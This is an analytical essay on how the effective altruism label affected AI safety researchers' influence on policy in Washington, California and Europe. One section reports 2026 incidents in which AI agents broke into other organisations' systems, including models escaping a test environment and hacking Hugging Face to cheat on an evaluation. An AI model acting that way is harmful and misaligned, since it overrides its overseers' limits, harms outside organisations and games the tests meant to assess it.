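# The influence of AI safety researchers outside the United States, and what it shows about the cost of effective altruism's damaged reputation

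## What is being compared, and what counts as influence?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Part of it treats catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence as a top priority, and its largest AI funder has paid for research on that risk since 2015. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 and a boardroom fight at OpenAI in 2023 damaged the movement's reputation. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States then used the movement's name against people who warn about AI, whether or not they had ties to the movement.

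Researchers with similar ideas, and sometimes the same people, have also worked with governments in Britain, the European Union and Asia. If they kept more influence there, that would give some indication of how much harm the damaged reputation did in Washington.

### A movement, a funder and a field

EA goes back to 2009, when two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and working out which causes save the most lives per dollar.

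Effective altruists look for problems that few other people are working on, because money and effort go further there, and these problems tend to sound strange. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's forum, gives the example of AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety teams, because they thought AI could do enormous good but could also destroy humanity.

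Most of the money has come through Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In its notice of the name change, the organisation put its giving with Good Ventures at over $4 billion and said it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* gives a later figure of more than $5 billion for Tuna and Moskovitz. Some of the money went to the EA community itself, The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported.

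So a grant from this funder is a real but weak tie to EA. The same funder supported late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine and campaigns to build more housing in American cities, and nobody assumes that the vaccine researchers adopted EA's philosophy by taking the money. We should be just as slow to assume it of a computer scientist who accepted a grant to study dangerous capabilities.

Effective altruism (EA) and AI safety research overlap but are not the same. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development has for years received much more money than AI (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Robinson has an obvious interest in saying so now, but some people who fear advanced AI also want nothing to do with EA. In *Effective Altruism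 is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and that humanists should take over the cause. In American politics, even a critic like Williams could easily be labelled an effective altruist.

A "safety researcher" is someone who works on severe risks from advanced AI, in a university, institute, company or government, with or without a tie to EA. An "EA-linked" researcher must have a documented tie, which can be a self-description, a post in one of the movement's organisations, or a grant from one of its funders. The kind of tie matters, and it can change over time. According to AFP, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a key figure in the movement's early days and now keeps a distance from it.

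### Two scandals, a new administration and a summer of break-ins

FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of EA and had deep ties to the movement. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), written by a hostile critic, traces those ties to a lunch with MacAskill in 2012. In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, which made a criminal the most famous representative of a movement that claimed to be unusually careful about doing good.

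EA stigma is the loss of trust that a person or proposal suffers by being associated with effective altruism. A movement can be stigmatised and rich at the same time, and effective altruism's funding has recovered. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told the Financial Times that the organisation took "a hit from FTX" and has since "more than recovered". Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* relays the newspaper's figures of $1.2 billion in donations in 2024 and about $2 billion in 2025.

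On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, the board of OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman was back within days, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. McCauley had a documented tie to effective altruism through a place on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Daily Beast reported that both directors also sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in an Oxford institute. An OpenAI spokesman denied that any of the directors were effective altruists, but the press mostly still treated the firing as a story about the movement. In its summary of *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023), The Wall Street Journal wrote that the firing showed the movement's influence and Altman's return showed its limits. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts,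 2023) stated its conclusion in its title. The movement was already associated with the FTX fraud, and it now also looked like a faction willing to wreck the best-known AI company over a theory.

Later evidence does not fit that picture well. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board acted because trust between it and Altman had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. At a trial in 2026, more than two years after the first account spread, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (The Journal, *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*). Fortune (2026) reported that the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and then backing Altman's return because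 he feared the company would be destroyed.

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration worked to prevent AI regulation. By September 2026, several of its officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

Then, in the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had been breaking into other people's computers. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, put the announcements in order:

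| Announced in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | A system under test used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Models playing a hacking exercise broke into three real organisations; the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | A model reached the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company |
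| 18 September | Google | Gemini had hacked three companies in May during a security test |
| 24 September | OpenAI | Australia's prime minister revealed that an agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June; it reached no personal information |

OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation they were taking, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", a figure reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That day it paused the training of its most advanced models. In October it disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company rated two of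 them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Critics of the industry attribute many of these episodes to ordinary security lapses by the companies. The episodes also fall short of what safety researchers mean by loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. OpenAI could still pause its training, and did. But a minister in any country who had dismissed the idea of losing control of AI in 2023 would have found that harder to do by October 2026, whatever they thought of effective altruists. A safety researcher who gained a hearing after these episodes may have done so because of them, so evidence from before July 2026 is better for judging the effect of reputation.

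### Five questions about influence

Influence is easy to overstate, since a list of committee members is public and the fate of their drafts usually isn't. Five questions help, and they apply to every case in the same way:

1. Do safety researchers hold posts or advisory seats?
2. Do they write the text?
3. Do their ideas appear in it?
4. Does it bind anyone?
5. Does it survive a change of government or an industry campaign?

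Appointments are the easiest thing to document but the weakest evidence of influence, because even formal power can achieve very little. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire their chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it, but California Insider quotes Altman as saying that "in practice it didn't quite work".

Whether safety researchers helped write a text and whether their ideas appear in it are separate questions, because either can happen without the other. A safety researcher may draft a text whose substance colleagues then remove, or officials may adopt the ideas without any safety researcher taking part. An idea has to be fairly specific to count as the field's. Almost everyone is in favour of "trustworthy" AI, but far fewer people would write into a policy that humans might lose control of a system, that a developer must add safeguards or stop once a model reaches a set level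 of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), or that people outside the company must test the model before release. Where those three ideas appear, the people who wrote the policy have probably at least read safety researchers' work.

Binding force ranges from a law with fines to a scientific report that obliges nobody. Voluntary codes fall somewhere between, depending on what happens to a company that refuses to sign. Survival takes time to observe. A rule that nobody has yet tried to remove hasn't been tested, and it will be too early to judge some of the newest arrangements.

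### A seat, a pen and a footnote

In 2018 the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), a group of 52 experts, began work on ethics guidelines for the European Commission. One member was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. He is more an ethicist than a safety researcher, but some of what he wanted in the guidelines was exactly what safety researchers would have asked for. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Metzinger also worked with others on a section about long-term risks.

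That section was still in the December 2018 draft. Its subjects included artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote on self-improving AI explained that a system that builds its own successors might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully built those values in. The drafters thought the probability might be very low and the harm very high, and they considered this reason enough to keep watching. They also warned readers that the section had been "highly controversial" within the group.

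The final guidelines, published in April 2019, kept very little of this. Company representatives and lobbyists made up half the group, and according to members interviewed for *No red lines* (Klöver and Fanta), they pushed until the words "red lines" and "non-negotiable" were removed. In March, Metzinger (2019) had already complained in slides for a European Parliament panel that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated".

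Different people opposed the long-term section. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics who work on ethics, threatened to withdraw if it stayed in. The group worked by consensus, so the threat mattered. Only a footnote remained, recording that some members took long-term risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Metzinger still rated the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but he also called them "a compromise of which I am not proud" in a newspaper article. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped with some of the deleted text, quoted that article in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

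Metzinger does well on the first two questions, because he had a seat on the expert group and for a while did some of its drafting. But his ideas about long-term risk got only a footnote. The guidelines were not binding, because the Commission had asked for a voluntary document, and the red lines were dropped after one round of lobbying. FTX's collapse can't explain any of this, because it happened more than three years later. Safety ideas could fail in Brussels for other reasons, and what researchers achieved there later has to be measured from that low starting point.

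### The comparison

If the stigma reduced safety researchers' influence, that influence should have held up better where the effective altruism label carried less stigma. After 2022, researchers in Britain, the EU and Asia should have got further through the five questions than their colleagues in Washington, and the gap should have widened as American politicians used the label more.

However, effective altruism also exists outside the United States. The movement began in Oxford, and Britain has had plenty of effective altruists for as long as anywhere. Britain is therefore a useful case. If British officials kept listening to EA-linked researchers after FTX, ties to the movement can't have been disqualifying on their own. The expectation would be wrong if safety researchers did no better abroad than in Washington. It would also be much less convincing if they did better for reasons unrelated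 to reputation, such as a government already inclined to regulate.

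## How was the effective altruism label used in US fights over AI policy?

People who used effective altruism against AI safety researchers usually began by pointing out that one funder supported many of the experts who were warning Washington about AI. They then attacked the experts' motives, claiming that the experts belonged to a cult or wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the big companies they are supposed to restrain. Finally, they applied both claims to a particular appointee or bill. The funding is well documented, but most of the alleged motives are not, and charges against named people were often based on little more than their employers and acquaintances.

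### Who paid the fellows

In October 2023, a month before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows in government were specialists on loan, an arrangement whose cost nonprofits can cover under a 1970 law. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022.

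The three senators who led the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also paid for much of the outside expertise that these offices relied on. It gave $97 million in two grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and more than $15 million in spring 2023 to the RAND Corporation, a think tank with a long history of government work. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network. He told them that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen it, and asked them to keep it "off the public internet". RAND's spokesman explained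 that the document wasn't final.

The critics in the article mostly wanted more regulation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would legislate on AI once and then lose interest. Raji added that a licensing regime would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had ties to the funder, Open Philanthropy. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

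Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most capable models would burden those same companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme pursued no policy goals and didn't choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk. Politico then found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also welcomed ideological diversity.

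Much of this criticism is fair. If one donor pays for a senator's adviser, the think tank that briefs the adviser and the advocacy group that endorses the resulting bill, the senator may hear one opinion three times and mistake it for a consensus. This would be a problem even if everyone involved were sincere. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows came from, which seems a modest request. Other organisations also fund congressional fellows, and Zwetsloot said he would prefer the government to have enough experts of its own.

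The article contained less evidence of what the fellows had done. It relied on a web page listing their expected duties, which included "drafting legislation", and on photographs of two fellows at a Senate forum. The senators' offices that replied said that the senators made the decisions, or that the fellow had little to do with AI policy.

### From funding to a cult

*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another article on the movement's arrival in the capital, described "a small army of adherents" and quoted the view that the movement had become a cult. Critics who call it a cult no longer need to show that a grant influenced anyone, because they can attribute anything a person says to membership. They do need to know who the members are, which is hard to establish.

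The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, published in March 2024, used indirect evidence to link people to effective altruism. The article was about a report on AI risk that the State Department had paid for. Edouard Harris, one of the report's writers, said he was not an effective altruist. The Daily Beast replied that he probably shared many of the movement's views, because he had posted for years on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with people who worry about AI, and had once worked with an institute in the same field. It also treated "P(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, as the movement's term. Schumer had asked witnesses for their P(doom), and Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, had put hers at 15%. The article cited both as signs that effective altruist ideas were spreading through the government.

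By that standard, almost anyone who discusses the risk is suspect. The article also needed a correction about the part RAND played in guiding President Biden's executive order on AI.

RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, is a less clear-cut case. Politico called Matheny "a luminary in the effective altruist community". The ties it documented were institutional. Matheny had been founding director of CSET, had discretion over Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND, and had joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-person body that Anthropic had set up. Matheny had also recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Whatever Matheny believes about doing good, it is reasonable to ask whether someone with a formal role at an AI company should advise Congress to license AI companies. RAND's answer, that it had reviewed the position for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest,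 doesn't depend on those beliefs either.

### Paul Christiano and the US AI Safety Institute

In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that housed the new US AI Safety Institute, had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano had led a safety team at OpenAI and pioneered a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. According to the report, the staff feared that his association with effective altruism and with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions, "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity".

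VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and didn't say whether they worked at NIST. It described Christiano as known for his ties to effective altruism but didn't specify those ties. So we know somebody close to the events was using the label, but not how many scientists agreed.

Some of the reported unease had little to do with effective altruism. One source complained that managers had rushed Christiano's hiring. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but sympathised with NIST's scientists. Their agency measures things, and the government was asking it to evaluate hypothetical dangers. In December 2023 House members from both parties had also complained to NIST that it was planning to award research grants for the institute,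 possibly including one to RAND, without announcing a competition.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed Christiano despite the objections. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named him as Head of AI Safety, alongside four other senior appointments. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes her stated reason, that the new leaders were "the best in their fields". The objectors had applied the label directly to a person with reported ties to the movement, sixteen months after FTX collapsed, but did not prevent his appointment.

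### SB 1047 and the governor's reasons

California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in 2024, was the most ambitious attempt to write safety researchers' ideas into American law. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. The bill required developers to test those models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, submit to yearly audits, and certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May.

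California's AI bill SB-1047 had real ties to effective altruism. One of its three co-sponsors was the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, was the bill's main intellectual influence. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things."

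Ball made the full case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, writing that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name" and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks had also co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services under the new law. This was a serious conflict of interest, and the public needed to know about it. Hendrycks announced a plan to divest after the magazine Pirate Wires reported it.

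Ball's explanation of Wiener's own position on AI was weaker. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to campaigns for more housing, including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. Ball took this as evidence of a long relationship that explained Wiener's position. But a politician's support for housing doesn't imply a view on superintelligence. According to a New York Times report cited by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco. The bill's other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, also supported it.

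Opponents' public arguments were mostly about the bill itself. Local News Matters (2024) reported that opponents emphasised the cost of compliance and the harm to startups, while supporters replied that hardly any startup would reach the $100 million threshold. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, feared being held liable for what strangers did with their models. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged the governor to veto the bill because of the obligations it would create, and that Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

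Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the message to the state senate, Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

- The bill picked out models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.
- Covering only the largest models could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards even to basic functions of a large model.
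- Rules should follow from empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom did not mention effective altruism or the bill's funders, and he did not question anybody's motives. Like Pelosi, he called the bill "well-intentioned", nearly the opposite of what Ball and Tan had alleged. He also agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

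Politicians don't always publish their real reasons. The label may have helped to turn the technology industry against the bill, and the industry's opposition surely mattered to a governor of California. But investors and large companies had obvious reasons to fight a liability law whoever wrote it, and Hendrycks said at the time that venture capitalists would have opposed it "irrespective of its content". In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener blamed the lack of binding rules partly on Congress's "continuing paralysis" over technology. The stigma could have made the opposition louder, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome.

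### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Until 2025, mostly journalists, academics and investors used the label. Under Trump, a senior official, David Sacks, took it up. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's "AI czar" until early 2026 and then became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

The administration's dislike of the safety agenda was evident before Sacks said much about effective altruism. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the companies demanding the most regulation were often those that already dominated the market. The newsletter From the New World, which celebrated the speech, went further than Vance by tying the safety movement to Sam Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz, and it called seeking regulation to hurt competitors the "SBF strategy". Listeners already hostile to the movement could make that connection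 without being told, so the label may have mattered even in speeches that never mention it. Any such effect is hard to measure, but the possibility is a reason not to treat the label's absence from an official document as final proof that it didn't matter.

In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that he found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

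A few weeks later Sacks attacked the movement as a whole, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

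Neither figure is strong evidence for Sacks's claim. The $1 billion covers all efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, so it includes technical research as well as advocacy. China and the United States differ in so many other ways that the poll can't isolate the effect of philanthropy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. The public's main worries are therefore not the ones the donors would have paid to promote. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognised.

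Sacks also changed his account of Anthropic's motive. On a podcast in March 2026 he objected to a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need federal approval to release models or sell chips, and suggested that Anthropic's position might owe more to ideology than to a wish to keep out competitors (MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported the remarks approvingly). By November he was talking about regulatory capture again. A company could have both motives, but a critic who switches between them can explain any proposal Anthropic makes. Neither account fits well with the June 2024 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the regulation envisioned in SB 1047 was coming too early.

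### Preemption

Companies and investors who wanted light regulation made preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, their main goal. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that sought to preempt state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy and to establish a "minimally burdensome" national framework. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a task force would challenge state laws in court on the grounds that they interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with federal rules or forced companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Child safety laws were exempt. Many lawyers doubted that the order could achieve much by itself, because the Constitution gives only Congress the power to preempt state laws.

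The administration's stated concern was a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". OpenAI had made the same argument, about the cost of complying with many different laws, against SB 1047 sixteen months earlier. The reasons that the German Marshall Fund reports do not include effective altruism. Still, Sacks, who was part of the same White House that issued the order, had blamed Anthropic for the state laws only two months before.

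In 2026 lawmakers also used preemption as a bargaining chip. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined safety rules for frontier AI with preemption of state laws. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that she was persuaded to join by the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities. The model's abilities changed her mind, whatever she thought of the people who had been predicting them.

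### What gained ground anyway

The year after the veto, Newsom signed another AI safety bill by Wiener. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state, and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel. Violations can cost up to $1 million each. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical. Seven more states introduced similar bills. Across all nine states, the German Marshall Fund counted four bills from Democrats, four from Republicans and one with sponsors from both parties.

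Wiener and Newsom were involved with both SB 1047 in 2024 and the later SB 53, and the effective altruism label had become more common in between. But SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, while SB 1047 would have barred the release of some models. Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025) discussed what Wiener had learned from the earlier defeat on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. The simplest reading of the two bills is that safety researchers' ideas could become law in California once they burdened the industry less.

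In Washington, the pressure for regulation increasingly came from inside AI companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei asked in June 2026 for mandatory tests of frontier models, including tests for loss of control. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. In September, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, and Altman agreed within hours.

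Sacks answered that the companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted the industry to be disciplined by product liability, meaning lawsuits over harm already done, rather than by an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

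Amodei published more detailed proposals on 30 November. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the proposals would have Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the laboratories, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. They would also let the government block a training run or a release. Sacks called this "regulatory capture", arguing that large laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't.

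This objection is serious, and it doesn't depend on effective altruism. Some people who want strong regulation share the suspicion behind it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the company winning the race design the rules. Whether Amodei's plan would have the effect Sacks fears depends on which models it covers. A rule limited to frontier AI wouldn't affect most of those small businesses, though safety advocates have warned about small models too.

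By the autumn, politicians also had many other complaints about AI executives. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) collected criticism from both parties. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, objected to Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary", while Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said nobody could trust billionaires to keep the public safe. Administration officials were angry that Anthropic had been slow to tell them about incidents in which its models had affected government websites. None of the people Curi quotes mentions effective altruism. Anthropic had recently damaged its standing with a draft bill that included preemption, which it had mostly opposed, and one of its policy officials had to take back parts of the bill.

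In November's midterm elections, two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections, took opposite sides on AI policy. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and preemption. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put spending by the industry's side at $27.9 million and by safety and populist groups at $44.4 million.

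Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In November, the industry's network lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculated that most of the money crypto and AI groups had put into close contests went to losing candidates.

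These results were good for AI regulation but less clearly good for safety researchers. Voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but a data centre's electricity bill has little to do with loss of control over AI. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Yet Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who had reason to claim a victory for the Center for AI Safety's cause, wrote in *AISN #85* that the effect on the congressional results was unclear, since more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

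### Federal and state influence compared

The five questions about influence have quite different answers in Washington and in the states.

| Question | Federal policy | State policy |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety researchers hold posts or advisory seats? | Yes under Biden, including Christiano's post; under Trump, a leading critic of the movement helped to run AI policy | Few formal posts; the Center for AI Safety worked as a bill's co-sponsor |
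| Do they write the text? | They circulated proposals, and RAND advised on Biden's order | Yes for SB 1047, to a large extent; their part in SB 53 and RAISE is less clear |
| Do their ideas appear in it? | Yes, mainly as testing for national security risks | Yes, in a milder form: published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Does it bind anyone? | The companies' accord is voluntary, and Congress had passed no new law by early December 2026 | Yes, with fines |
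| Does it survive? | In part | So far, though Congress could still override the state laws |

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission centred on American innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan still directed the center to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, which is much of what safety researchers had wanted from the institute. The German Marshall Fund therefore advised Europeans to talk to Washington about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity and to avoid the phrase "AI safety".

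That advice suggests that the trouble went beyond effective altruism. In March 2025, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists, and asked them to work on "reducing ideological bias". Fairness was the cause of people like Raji, who had criticised effective altruism's network in 2023. The administration was turning against the vocabulary it associated with its predecessor, and it dropped Raji's priorities along with Christiano's.

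Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2023, even though safety researchers were at their most welcome then. They had fellows in Senate offices, allies at RAND and a sympathetic White House. EA stigma may have weakened their position later, but Congress had failed to act before Sacks started using the label.

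## Did the label carry less weight outside the United States?

The comparison with Britain, the EU and Asia only works if the effective altruism label carried less weight there than in Washington. That can't be assumed just because the loudest attacks came from Americans. "Less weight" could mean that fewer people abroad had heard of the movement, that fewer of those who had heard of it thought badly of it, or that politicians abroad didn't use the label to attack people. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a label that hardly any voter recognises can still keep a candidate out of a government post if the two or three people making the appointment recognise it and think badly of it.

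### How many people have heard of effective altruism

Most of the careful polling on effective altruism comes from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for charities and funders, some of which are part of the movement. Nearly all of that polling covers Americans.

In 2023 YouGov polled 1,000 Americans about effective altruism and reported that 22% were familiar with it. The think tank Rethink Priorities disputed the figure in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023). People don't like to look ignorant to a pollster, and "effective" and "altruism" are ordinary words that seem to make sense together. In 2025, when Rethink Priorities included an invented movement, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", on a list, 8% of people claimed to have heard of it.

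So its researchers also ask anyone who picks effective altruism from the list whether they have at least a basic understanding of it, and then have them explain it in their own words. Under the strict count, an answer passes only if it clearly mentions one of the movement's core ideas, somebody associated with it, or the scandals. A looser count accepts vaguer answers.

Most people who say they have heard of effective altruism fail these checks. The survey behind Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* took place in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. Of its 6,130 American respondents, 19% said they had heard of the movement and 2.6% passed the strictest checks. In October 2023, 16% said they had heard of it and between 1% and 3% passed, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. In early 2025, in a sample of about 5,600, 12% said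 they had heard of it and 1–2% passed. Rethink Priorities changed its checks between surveys, so these numbers don't show that awareness fell. But if FTX had made effective altruism a household name, the later percentages would be much higher.

In the same 2025 survey, 20% of Americans said they had heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, and 62% said the same of OpenAI. The researchers didn't check those answers in the same way, so both figures are probably too high. Even so, far more Americans seem to have heard of Bankman-Fried than of effective altruism.

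The Netherlands seems to be the only other country with a comparable figure. In *EA Netherlands*, their review of the Dutch movement's year, Herbert and mariekedev (2026) gave an early result from a representative survey they had commissioned from Rethink Priorities. The survey put genuine awareness of effective altruism at 0.5–1.5%, about the American level. No such poll appears to exist for Britain, Germany, the Nordic countries or Japan.

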